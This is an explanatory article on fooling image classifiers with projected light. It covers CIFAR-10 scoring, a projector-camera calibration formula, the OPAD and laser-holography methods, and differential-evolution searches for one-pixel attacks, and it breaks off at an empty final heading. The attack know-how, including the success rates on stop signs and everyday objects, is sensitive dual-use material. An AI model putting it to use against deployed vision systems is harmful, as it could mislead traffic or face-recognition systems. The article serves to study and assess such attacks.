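# Attacking a CIFAR-10 image classifier with projected light: non-targeted, targeted and transient attacks

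## Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 and adversarial examples

In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, described how to attack an image classifier using only a projector. They shone patterns of light on a printed picture of a horse, a toy car and later ten toy figurines, while a web camera photographed each scene for the classifier. The light lowered the classifier's confidence in the right answer for the horse picture, the car and six of the ten figurines, without changing the objects themselves.

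In their discussion Nichols and Jasper list three properties of light-based attacks, one line for each:

- Such attacks can be targeted or non-targeted: the attacker can aim for a particular wrong answer or settle for any wrong answer.
- They do not modify the physical object in a permanent way.
- They can be a transient effect that occurs at specified times.

The list describes light attacks in general, and Nichols and Jasper don't support any item with its own argument or measurement. Later researchers have repeated parts of it. For example, *SPAA* (2020) says that projectors have the advantages of leaving the object untouched and having a transient effect. The item about targeted and non-targeted attacks is the hardest to judge without some background, because it concerns the label a classifier returns, while most of the 2018 measurements concern the score behind the label.

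### From pixels to scores

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a grid of numbers. A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels with three values each (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in total. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the early layers slide small filters across the picture to detect edges, colours and textures, and later layers combine the filters' responses to detect larger shapes. Nichols and Jasper used ResNet38, a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.

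*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard way to train a network. A training program adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. The weights stay fixed after training, and an attacker with a projector can change only the numbers that go into the network.

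The last layer produces one raw number for each class, which may be of any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax usually turns these raw numbers into scores. If $z_i$ is the raw number for class $i$, the score is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to exactly 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

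The softmax score for each class depends on the raw numbers for all the classes. If, with invented numbers, a picture of a horse gives a raw number of 4 for horse, 1 for deer and 0 for each of the eight other classes, the score for horse is 0.84. If a patch of light then raises the raw number for deer to 5 and changes nothing else, the score for horse drops to 0.26 and the score for deer rises to 0.70, although the raw number for horse is still 4. The score of the true class (the correct label of the object in view) can therefore fall because the light hid something horse-like or because it added something deer-like, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

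### CIFAR-10 and its closed set of labels

The classifier in the 2018 experiment sorted images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 per class. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* divides them into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The collection dates from 2009, according to the UCI machine learning repository. Its makers drew the images from a larger set, Tiny Images, and labelled them more reliably. They intended to use CIFAR-10 to evaluate generative models, but it became one of the most common tests for classifiers.

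Accuracy on the test images varies widely between networks. Random guessing gives 10%. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) reports less than 50% for a network with a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (Erkek, Balci and Halay, 2026) reports about 75% on validation images with a basic training pipeline. Researchers usually quote a human accuracy of 94%, from a 2011 test. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports the same accuracy after 3.29 seconds of training.

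The best CIFAR-10 classifiers have almost no room left to improve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 99.50% and a median of 98.90% among results from a public leaderboard, while a plain ResNet-18, a relative of the network in the 2018 experiment, reaches 93.02%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% for a single linear layer on top of a very large pretrained vision model, or about 40 errors in 10,000 images. All these accuracies are for photographs from the same collection as the training images and do not carry over to webcam pictures of toys on a table. Nichols and Jasper do not report the test accuracy of their ResNet38.

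A classifier of this kind cannot answer "none of these". Its ten scores must add up to 1 whatever is in front of the camera, and one class must come out highest. For example, in Krizhevsky's class definitions, "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The classifier will still give a photograph of a pickup one of the ten labels, all of which are wrong. A high score also does not prove that the object is there. Papernot and colleagues recall an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which a network labelled an image full of noise as a television with high confidence.

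The closed list of classes helps an attacker because any score the light takes from the true class must go to the other nine. Nichols and Jasper point out that the resulting mistakes tend to be stranger than they would be with a longer list. A model trained on many kinds of flowers could confuse a rose with a tulip, while a CIFAR-10 model may have to label a frog as an airplane. However, the one wrong label they report is a mild mistake, a toy car classified as a truck.

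### Adversarial examples, digital and physical

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) broadly defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds that the change to the original is often so small that a person may not notice it and still recognises the object. Papernot and colleagues describe an early example in which Szegedy and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a vehicle and a network classified it as an ostrich. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues made a network classify a digit as another digit of their choice in 97.10% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the input values on average.

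The projected square of 2018 fits only the broad definition, since Nichols and Jasper say that a person can see it. This matters when comparing it with published robustness figures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey correctly classifies 93.6% of untouched images and 75.28% under a standard attack, but that attack can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A bright patch of light on a dark object can easily exceed that limit.

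The ostrich and the digits came from digital attacks, in which the attacker changes the image file sent to the classifier. This requires some access to the path between camera and classifier. Nichols and Jasper mention intercepting images on their way to an online recognition service as one possibility. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene that the camera records. NIST cites the work of Sharif and colleagues as one of the first cases. Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on eyeglass frames, and a face recognition system whose camera and software were working normally either failed to detect the wearer or mistook the wearer for another person.

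Physical attacks are harder to control than digital ones. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that they usually need much larger changes, because the changes have to survive distance, angle, lighting and the camera. Results from one setting may also not carry over to the other. In an experiment with ballots, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compared attacks on image files with the same attacks after printing and scanning. The methods that worked best on the files were mostly not the ones that worked best on paper, and the printed attacks that stayed closest to the digital original did not succeed more often.

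Projecting light onto a scene is a physical attack. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) groups textures projected onto traffic signs with stickers and printed garments. The attacker sends an image file to the projector, and the classifier receives a photograph of the lit scene, so the attacker influences the photograph without editing its pixels directly.

### Three grades of effect

Papernot and colleagues rank attacks by their effect on the classifier's output. The mildest, confidence reduction, lowers the score of the true class, whether or not the label changes. A non-targeted attack, which many publications, including NIST's, call "untargeted", succeeds if the predicted label is anything but the true class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the predicted label is one that the attacker chose in advance. Papernot and colleagues also distinguish attacks that start from a given input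 from attacks that can use any input. Projector attacks are of the first kind, because the attacker always starts from an existing object.

The invented scores below are for a picture of a horse. The attacker in the targeted case has chosen "dog" beforehand.

| Situation | Horse | Deer | Dog | Other seven, together | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | horse |
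| Confidence reduction, score above one half | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | horse |
| Confidence reduction, score below one half | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | horse |
| Non-targeted success | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 | deer |
| Targeted success | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | dog |

The row that ends in "deer" would count as a failure for an attacker who wanted "dog". But any targeted success is also a non-targeted success, as long as the target label is wrong.

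The table also shows why a falling score is weaker evidence than a changed label. As long as the true class scores above 0.5, the other nine classes share less than 0.5, so none of them can overtake it and the label stays correct. Below 0.5, an error is possible but not certain. If the horse class scores 0.40, the label changes only if another class holds more than 0.40 of the remaining 0.60. With ten classes, an error is certain only when the true class scores below 0.1, because the other nine then share more than 0.9 and at least one of them must exceed 0.1.

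When the score is between 0.1 and 0.5, a reader needs the highest rival score or the predicted label to tell whether the classifier was wrong. The 2018 horse picture had a final score of 0.22, but Nichols and Jasper do not report its predicted label. They do report the rival's score for the toy car, which confirms that the classifier got it wrong.

How much a drop in confidence alone matters depends on how the system uses the classifier's output. A system that acts only on the top label treats a horse at 0.40 the same as a horse at 0.90, but one that acts only on scores above a threshold, say 0.8, may ignore the object after the same drop. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey from the same year as the projector experiment, lists confidence reduction among an attacker's possible goals and adds that the literature on adversarial examples had not explored it.

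### An easy first target

Nichols and Jasper call their classifier a relatively easy first target because it has low resolution and few parameters (the weights and similar values set during training). They planned to move on to stronger models.

If a toy fills a quarter of the frame, it occupies only 256 pixels after the software shrinks the photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, and a lit patch of 8 by 8 pixels covers a quarter of the toy. At this low resolution, the rest of the toy has hardly any fine detail, such as the spokes of a wheel or the texture of a coat, that could outweigh the patch.

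It is less clear whether having fewer parameters makes a network easier to attack. Nichols and Jasper don't give a count for ResNet38, but CIFAR-10 networks can be very small. The one in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (2025) has 552,874 parameters and classifies 86% of the test images correctly, while the DINOv3 model has about 7 billion parameters. A small network may plausibly rely on cruder features that light can disrupt more easily. But large networks aren't safe just because of their size, since NIST describes adversarial examples as widespread across many kinds of model.

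Nichols and Jasper warn that testing an attack only on a weak model makes it impossible to properly separate the attack's success from the model's weakness. Their own classifier's predictions varied with an object's distance and orientation even without projected light. As a partial check, they ran all the collected photographs through a ResNet50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, which is a much bigger dataset with different classes. The network's top label also changed under the light, but they published no scores for it because the ImageNet classes did not correspond to the ten in CIFAR-10.

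## How projected light changes the camera's image

The projector turns the attacker's image file into light, which mixes with the room's light, bounces off a surface and passes through a lens to the camera's sensor. The camera then sets the exposure and colours, and software shrinks the photograph before it goes to the classifier. Each step distorts the pattern, and some patterns cannot reach the classifier.

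### A formula for the captured image

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe the path from projector to camera with a short formula:

$$g = V\,M(f) + b$$

Here $f$ is the image the computer sends to the projector, with a red, green and blue value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $g$ is the image the camera records. The attack method, OPAD, uses the formula to predict $g$ without taking a photograph.

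The function $M$ is the projector's response. It converts each value in the file into an amount of light, separately for red, green and blue, and is usually nonlinear. On a projector whose output follows the input raised to the power 2.2, a common setting for displays, a value of 0.5 produces only about 22% of the full light. $M$ does not depend on what the projector points at.

For each pixel, the matrix $V$ holds nine numbers, which give how much each unit of projected red, green or blue light raises the camera's red, green and blue values. Red light can raise the camera's green value a little, because the colour filters in projectors and cameras overlap. These numbers differ across the scene, since a white label and a red panel reflect the same light differently. They also depend on the distance and the camera's exposure, so an attacker has to measure them for each setup.

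The last term, $b$, is the contribution of ambient light, meaning all light that does not come from the attacker's projector. The attacker cannot control this light.

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020), a paper on projecting patterns onto a stop sign, gives figures for comparing projected light with ambient light. Common office projectors emit 2,000 to 3,000 lumens, a measure of total light output. A 2,000-lumen projector that fills one square metre lights it at 2,000 lux, about four times the ambient light in an office (500 lux). On a sunny day, when ambient light is about 18,000 lux, the same projector adds only 11%. Distance also weakens the pattern, because a projector with the same lens setting spreads its light over four times the area when it is twice as far away.

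The stop sign also shows how $V$ affects colour. Red paint absorbs most green and blue light, so even white light from the projector mainly raises the camera's red value. When Lovisotto and colleagues projected 27 different colours onto their sign, the white parts took on bluish tones, while the red parts produced only different shades of red. A printed sticker, by contrast, could have made any part of the sign black or white.

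To apply the formula to a new scene, Gnanasambandam and colleagues need six photographs:

- one under a uniform grey of 85, on the usual scale of 0 to 255
- three with a single colour raised from 85 to 140
- one under a uniform grey of 140
- one under a pattern that runs repeatedly through all the values from 0 to 255.

The differences between the photographs show how much each projected colour changes each of the camera's colour values. If raising the red input lifts the camera's red value by 40 and its green value by 4, red light adds a tenth as much to the green value as to the red. The last photograph shows the projector's curve. Gnanasambandam and colleagues avoid the brightest and darkest parts of that curve because the predictions become unstable there.

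The formula is still a simplification. It links each camera pixel to a single projector pixel, so it doesn't account for blur or for light that bounces from one object to another. It also assumes the camera's settings stay fixed.

### A pale surface and a dark one

A version with one colour channel shows how much the surface matters. Suppose that a surface reflects a share $r$ of the light that reaches it, that the room supplies an amount $a$ of light and that the projector supplies an amount $z$. The camera value is then

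$$g = \min\bigl(1,\; r\,(a + z)\bigr)$$

because the sensor cannot record more than its maximum, here set to 1. In the terms of the full formula, $r$ plays the part of $V$, $z$ is $M(f)$ and $ra$ is $b$. The table uses invented numbers and a projector that adds 0.6 units of light.

| Surface and room | Share reflected | Room light | Value before | Value with projector | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
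| Pale surface, dim room | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Dark surface, dim room | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Pale surface, bright room | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In the dim room, the same projected light adds eight times as much brightness to the pale surface as to the dark one. Most cameras boost dark tones when they store an image, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In the bright room, the pale surface would reach 1.28, but the sensor's maximum is 1, so the camera records less than half the increase it recorded in the dim room and loses any detail above the limit.

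A patch of light that falls across a dark toy and a pale wall can change the image more on the wall than on the toy. Nichols and Jasper let their projected square fall outside the object, and they noticed that a square on the background could significantly change the classifier's predictions.

### Adding light and removing it

Nichols and Jasper write that light is always additive and that adding light cannot turn a dark colour white. This is a fair rule for an ordinary projector, but in the one-channel formula the limit is the projector's power. Raising the dark surface to 0.80 would take 7.6 units of projected light instead of 0.6, nearly thirteen times as much. Only a surface that reflects no light is strictly impossible to turn white.

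The base illumination is the uniform black, grey or white frame to which the attacker adds the pattern, and it determines whether the pattern can also remove light. A pattern can only add light to a black base and only remove it from a fully white one, where the projector is already at its maximum. On a grey base, each cell of the pattern can be brighter or darker than the base. For example, a uniform base of 0.6 brings the pale surface in the dim room to 0.80. A black cell in that base lowers the surface to 0.32 but no further, because the room still supplies its own light.

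Nichols and Jasper used a black base for the horse picture and the toy car. For the ten figurines they switched to a white base to make the lighting more uniform, so any coloured square in the frame gave the scene less light than plain white would have. Their remark that light is additive still holds, but only compared with the scene when the projector is off. For the figurines they also dimmed the projector with a neutral density filter, a grey glass that weakens all colours about equally.

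Later researchers chose a grey base. *SPAA* uses a mid-grey of 128 because cameras produce a lot of noise in low light. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used 140 when they made a classifier classify a metal stop sign as a speed limit of 30. With the power curve of 2.2, a mid-grey base emits about 22% of the full light, so a pattern can add up to 78% but remove only 22%.

A grey or white base also makes it harder to choose a clean image for comparison. Gnanasambandam and colleagues use the photograph under the uniform base and state that most classifiers are robust to this brightness offset. They call the offset constant, but in their formula uniform light brightens pale surfaces more than dark ones. The 2018 classifier was far from robust to it, as plain white light alone cut the toy airplane's mean score from 1.000 to 0.151.

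Even a black base adds some light, since a projector cannot produce true black. Nichols and Jasper noticed that their projector adjusted the black background to make it look darker, and that the adjustment depended somewhat on the colour of the lit square. Changing the colour of one small square could therefore slightly alter the light on the whole scene.

### What the camera changes

Many webcams set their exposure automatically. When a bright patch appears, the camera may shorten the exposure, which darkens the whole photograph. If the exposure halves, the recorded brightness of a pale surface outside the patch drops from 0.32 to 0.16, although the light on it has not changed. Added light can therefore darken parts of the image even on a black base. Automatic colour balance can similarly cause the camera to reduce red everywhere when a red patch appears.

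Nichols and Jasper list changes in colour balance among the constraints on a light attack. They do not report their cameras' settings or measure the effect, so it is unclear how much of the drop in scores came from the lit patch and how much from the camera's reaction to it. Lovisotto and colleagues found that their camera needed a few frames to settle after each change in light.

Sensor noise makes two photographs of the same scene differ slightly, even on a fully manual camera. The noise grows in dim light, when the camera amplifies a weak signal. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced the noise by taking the median of ten consecutive frames. Without such a step, an attacker who compares two similar patterns by their scores may pick the worse one by chance.

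Low resolution gives a CIFAR-10 classifier some protection from noise. If the software averages pixels to shrink a 960 by 960 photograph to the 32 by 32 input, each input pixel is the mean of 900 camera pixels, and independent noise falls to a thirtieth of its original level. Averaging does not remove changes in exposure or colour balance, because they push all 900 values in the same direction.

Too much amplification can also ruin an attack. Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed a pattern for their stop sign with the camera's sensitivity set to ISO 800. The pattern also worked at ISO 200, 400 and 1600, but it failed at 3200, where many pixels had reached the sensor's maximum.

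Each of the 2018 patterns had a single pixel of variable colour in a 32-by-32 grid, but it changed many pixels in the camera's image because the projected square grows with distance. Nichols and Jasper do not give the actual figures, but suppose that the grid is 96 cm wide at the wall and the camera's view is 48 cm wide. Each cell is then 3 cm wide and covers 60 by 60 pixels, or 3,600 in total, of a photograph 960 pixels wide. In the classifier's input it still covers 2 by 2 pixels, or touches up to 3 by 3 if it does not line up with them. Their "single pixel" refers to a pixel in the file sent to the projector, so their attack is not directly comparable with digital attacks that change exactly one of the classifier's 1,024 input pixels.

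Blur spreads the light further. Gnanasambandam and colleagues often had to apply the same change to whole blocks of pixels, usually 4 by 4 or 8 by 8, because the projector and camera could not reproduce finer patterns.

### Which images a projector can produce

At any one point of the scene, the projector's possible settings form a cube, with red, green and blue each running from 0 to 1. The projector's curve stretches the cube into a box, and the colour mixing tilts and skews the box. The result contains every colour that the attacker can make the camera record at that point. Gnanasambandam and colleagues subtract the clean image and call the set of achievable changes $\Omega$:

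$$\Omega = \{\,V M(f_0+\delta) - V M(f_0)\;:\;0 \le f_0+\delta \le 1\,\}$$

where $f_0$ is the base illumination and $\delta$ is the pattern. In the one-channel example, the set corresponds to a range of camera values. If the projector's maximum is 1, the pale surface in the dim room can take any value from 0.32 to 1, the dark surface only values from 0.04 to 0.14, and the pale surface in the bright room only values from 0.80 to 1.

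According to Gnanasambandam and colleagues, bright red clothing is hard to attack with projected light because its red value is already too strong. When that value is close to the sensor's maximum, more red light changes almost nothing. The researchers suggest that defenders could therefore keep an object's key features close to saturation.

Apples are hard to attack because they are shiny. A shiny surface reflects much of the light in one direction, so the camera records either a small, overexposed highlight or very little of the pattern. Fabric and other rough surfaces scatter the light in all directions, which lets the attacker change the camera's image more. The attacker cannot change areas that the projector's light does not reach. *SPAA* describes a digital attack that placed part of its pattern in the shadow of a bucket, where a projector could not reproduce it.

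OPAD looks for an attack within the achievable set. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute one step of an ordinary digital attack on the photograph, using the internal weights of a classifier.
2. Run the formula backwards to find the projector image that would produce the altered photograph.
3. Cut off all values below 0 or above 1.
4. Run the formula forwards to find the photograph that the projector can really produce.

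In most of the experiments, the attacker projects the finished pattern once, after 20 rounds, whereas Nichols and Jasper had to photograph the scene for every candidate pattern. In a test on a cardigan, Gnanasambandam and colleagues left out the restriction to achievable changes, and the resulting image contained colours that the projector could not produce.

### Results on real objects

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested OPAD on a cardigan, a basketball, a mug and a teddy bear. They tried to get each object classified in turn as a poncho, wool, a buckler (a small shield) and a whiskey jug. They used two classifiers with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and two ways of limiting the size of the change. This meant four attempts for each pair of object and target, or 64 targeted attacks in total, of which 31 (48%) succeeded.

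| Target class | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wool | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Buckler | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All targets | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Whether the attack worked depended far more on the object than on the network. It succeeded in 17 of 32 attempts against VGG-16 and in 14 against ResNet-50. Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that the optics limited the attack, and that the teddy bear and the mug have small achievable sets.

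The results only partly support this explanation. The classifier labeled the mug as a jug three times out of four, and attacks on the teddy bear succeeded only when the target was wool, so resemblance between object and target probably also helped. Teddy bears are usually made of fabric, which should have made the bear one of the easier objects to attack. Gnanasambandam and colleagues do not report the size of the achievable set for each object, which would have tested the explanation directly.

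There is better evidence that modelling each surface point separately is worth the effort. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, had used a simpler calibration for patterns projected onto faces. They aligned the projector with the camera using a few matching points, then fitted a single colour correction for the whole scene. Their method assumes that the camera's response to two lights together is the sum of its responses to each alone, which is false once the sensor reaches its maximum.

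A single correction cannot work for surfaces that reflect very different fractions of the light. In the one-channel example, raising the camera value by 0.05 takes 0.0625 units of light on the pale surface and 0.5 on the dark one. Any single amount is therefore too much for the pale surface, too little for the dark one, or both.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real book, with VGG-16 as the classifier and 15 target classes such as "sea lion" and "microphone". OPAD reached the target in 10 of the 15 cases, including all three in which the single-correction method succeeded. The test was small, with one object, and the researchers had to adapt the other method from face recognition.

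The paper's "short answer is no" on whether an attacker can make the projected pattern unnoticeable. In a digital attack, the smallest change that fools the classifier depends only on how close the image is to the border between two classes. In a projected attack, the projector, surface and lens also alter the pattern, so the attacker has to make it stronger on a difficult surface. Getting the book classified as a "comic book" took a weaker pattern than getting it classified as a "pretzel", but both patterns were visible.

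*SPAA*, which replaces the formula with a learned simulation of projection, describes its patterns as stealthy. Its evidence is measured similarity between photographs, which does not show whether a bystander would notice the light.

### Lasers and other light sources

Besides projector attacks, the 2023 survey *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, lists attacks with LEDs, infrared light, laser beams and shadows. *Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* (2025) describes an attack closer to a projector attack, because it forms a chosen pattern on the target. The first of the two methods it combines uses the laser's wavelength to decide where to place the light. The wavelength matters because a laser of one colour cannot produce the range of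 colours that a projector can. In the formula, this shrinks the set of achievable changes at each point from a three-dimensional region to a line.

The second method forms the pattern with a spatial light modulator, a device that delays light by different amounts at different points. The delayed waves reinforce each other in some places on the target and cancel in others. To find the delays, the attacker uses the Gerchberg-Saxton algorithm, which alternately calculates the light at the modulator and at the target. Each time, it resets the brightness to the required values and keeps the calculated delays.

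This process can produce a fainter mirror image of the pattern, which throws light onto the wrong places. Marcinkevage's student poster from Penn State University, *Using Fourier Optics to Perform Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers*, calls these extra spots "ghost beams". Marcinkevage made a classifier mistake a tench (a fish) for a bullfrog, but only in simulation. The 2025 work adds a filtering step to suppress the mirror image and claims targeted errors in real camera systems. Its abstract gives no success rate, so its results can't be compared with OPAD's 31 of 64.

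An attacker can also put a spatial light modulator inside the camera's optics, as in *Light Lies* (2021), to alter the light before it reaches the sensor. The change in the photograph is hardly perceptible. This is not a projected-light attack, because the attacker shines nothing on the scene and needs access to the optical system.

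## Finding a pattern with a projector and camera in the loop

Nichols and Jasper found their light patterns by trial and error. They projected a candidate pattern, photographed the scene, read the classifier's scores and used a search program to choose the next pattern. They adapted the method from a digital attack from the year before that changes a single pixel of an image file.

### The digital one-pixel attack

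Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested how little of an image an attacker needs to change. They altered one pixel, about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, with no limit on the size of the change, whereas most earlier attacks altered many pixels slightly. On the three CIFAR-10 networks they attacked, each colour value of that pixel changed by 123 to 145 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255.

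A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, each of which can take about 16.8 million colours, giving some 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues could not try them all, so they used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by recombining them. They started with 400 random candidates and generated 400 more in each of up to 100 rounds, for a maximum of about 40,000 classifier evaluations. Finding an adversarial image took 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average for the CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 for an ImageNet network.

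The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. For targeted attacks, each combination of an image and a target class counts as one attack.

| Test images | Network | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | All convolutional network | 68.71% | 19.82% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | Network in network | 72.85% | 23.15% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | VGG16 | 63.53% | 17.09% |
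| CIFAR-10, original | All convolutional network | 22.60% | 3.56% |
| CIFAR-10, original | Network in network | 35.20% | 4.93% |
| CIFAR-10, original | VGG16 | 31.40% | 6.00% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.04% | not tested |

The Kaggle competition version of CIFAR-10 contains blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images, and Su and colleagues included images that the network already misclassified before the attack. On the original test set they used only correctly classified images, so the lower rates there are the fairer measure. The targeted attacks on the original set also used a smaller search, with 300 candidates and 50 rounds. The ImageNet rate comes from 150 images, and the network gave the wrong label it chose an average score of only 0.23.

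Choosing pixels and colours at random also changed the label for 49.70% of the Kaggle images on the all convolutional network and 41.72% on the network in network, but only 15.57% on VGG16. Su and colleagues describe this comparison inconsistently, mentioning 100 random changes per image in one place and 80,000 evaluations for both methods in another. Still, the high rates on the first two networks suggest that vulnerable pixels were common in them. A successful attack, including one with projected squares, therefore doesn't by itself show that the search method made the difference.

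Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and found that differential evolution remains the dominant approach, although newer methods need fewer evaluations because they first estimate which pixels matter most. They criticise the field for relying too much on small test collections. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) uses differential evolution as the baseline for a new one-pixel method on five CIFAR-10 classifiers.

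Searches that are allowed to change every pixel slightly can need far fewer evaluations of the classifier. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), the best method needed 494 on average for a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with each colour value changing by at most 5% of its range. This is hard to do with a projector, because blur and the colours of the surface distort such faint and detailed patterns.

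### Differential evolution step by step

Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, introduced the method for finding the lowest value of a function without knowing its slope. In the one-pixel attack, a candidate is a list of five numbers: the column $x$, the row $y$, and the red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$. A non-targeted search can use the score of the true class as the value to lower. It then runs as follows:

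1. Create a population of random candidates and measure the true class's score for each.
2. Take one candidate as the parent and pick three others at random, called $a$, $b$ and $c$.
3. Form a trial candidate from those three:

$$t = a + F\,(b - c)$$

4. Measure the score for the trial. If it is lower than the parent's score, the trial replaces the parent. Otherwise the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every candidate has been the parent once. This completes one generation, and the next one starts from the updated population.

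The factor $F$ controls the step size. Storn and Price allow values from 0 to 2, and Su and colleagues used 0.5. The table shows one update with invented numbers and $F = 0.5$.

| | x | y | R | G | B | Score of true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 20 | 9 | 40 | 200 | 60 | 0.81 |
| a | 12 | 18 | 200 | 90 | 30 | not needed |
| b | 22 | 10 | 240 | 60 | 120 | not needed |
| c | 16 | 14 | 180 | 100 | 40 | not needed |
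| b − c | 6 | −4 | 60 | −40 | 80 | |
| 0.5 (b − c) | 3 | −2 | 30 | −20 | 40 | |
| Trial | 15 | 16 | 230 | 70 | 70 | 0.74 |

The trial is a reddish pixel in column 15 and row 16. Its score of 0.74 is lower than the parent's 0.81, so it replaces the parent in the population. If it had scored 0.85, the program would have discarded it and kept the green parent. A real program also has to round positions to whole numbers and handle values outside the allowed range, for example by reducing a red value of 270 to 255.

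The step size depends on the difference $b - c$, so it adjusts as the search proceeds. At the start, the candidates are far apart and the steps are large. Once most of them have gathered around a promising position and colour, the differences shrink and the steps get smaller. If all the candidates become identical, every difference is zero and the search stops making progress.

The method compares each trial only with its own parent, so a mediocre candidate in a remote corner of the image can survive for many generations despite much better ones elsewhere, and may later contribute to a good trial. Nichols and Jasper describe the method slightly differently, saying it selects "a small number (potentially one)" of candidates for further refinement. They may have used another variant or summarised loosely.

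Storn and Price's full method also has a step called crossover, which copies some of the parent's numbers into the trial. In the example, crossover might keep the new position but restore the parent's green. Su and colleagues left this step out. Their printed formula has a plus sign between $b$ and $c$ instead of a minus sign. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they call it the usual formula. With a plus sign, the red value in the example would be 410, far above the maximum.

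For a targeted attack, the program instead keeps a trial if the score of the chosen wrong class rises. Su and colleagues did this in their main CIFAR-10 experiment and counted a non-targeted success if at least one of the nine targeted attacks succeeded. For ImageNet, they lowered the true class's score directly. Nichols and Jasper say only that they optimised their pattern to cause misclassification, but they report their results as falls in the true class's score.

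### When every evaluation is a photograph

To evaluate each candidate in the projector version, the computer draws a frame with one coloured pixel, the projector shows it, the webcam photographs the scene, and the classifier returns its scores for the photograph. The rule for forming and keeping candidates stays the same.

Because the search uses only scores, the attacker doesn't need a model of the optics. If a red square looks dull on a green toy, the measured score already reflects this. OPAD needs calibration photographs as well as gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input value changes slightly. *SPAA* gets its gradients from a learned simulation, but the simulated attacks differ somewhat from the real ones, and the method is sensitive to the light in the room.

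The attacker still needs a lot of access. The target classifier must return the true class's score for every photograph, or the attacker must have a similar classifier to practise on. If the target returns only a label, most trials look equally good until one changes the label, so the search has almost nothing to guide it. The attacker also needs a camera with nearly the same view as the target system's camera, and must light up the object repeatedly during the search.

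Physical evaluations are also slow. Storn and Price designed differential evolution so that many candidates can be evaluated in parallel, and a computer can easily classify hundreds of altered image files at once. But one projector aimed at one scene can test only one pattern at a time. If a cycle takes one second, the 16,000 evaluations that Su and colleagues needed on average for the all convolutional network would take almost four and a half hours. During that time, daylight may change or someone may bump the table.

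Nichols and Jasper do not report how many cycles they ran for the horse picture or the first toy car. In their later trial with ten figurines, they searched with a population of 50 over four rounds, taking 200 photographs per object. If the first round was the random starting population, only three rounds of improvement followed, compared with an average of 31 or more in the digital attack.

Two hundred photographs are very few for differential evolution. Storn and Price needed about 400 evaluations to find the minimum of a simple bowl-shaped function of three numbers, and a projected pixel is described by five. They wanted a nearly exact minimum, which an attacker doesn't need, but a search this short is probably still closer to picking the best of many random squares than to a thorough optimisation.

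### Camera noise and lucky candidates

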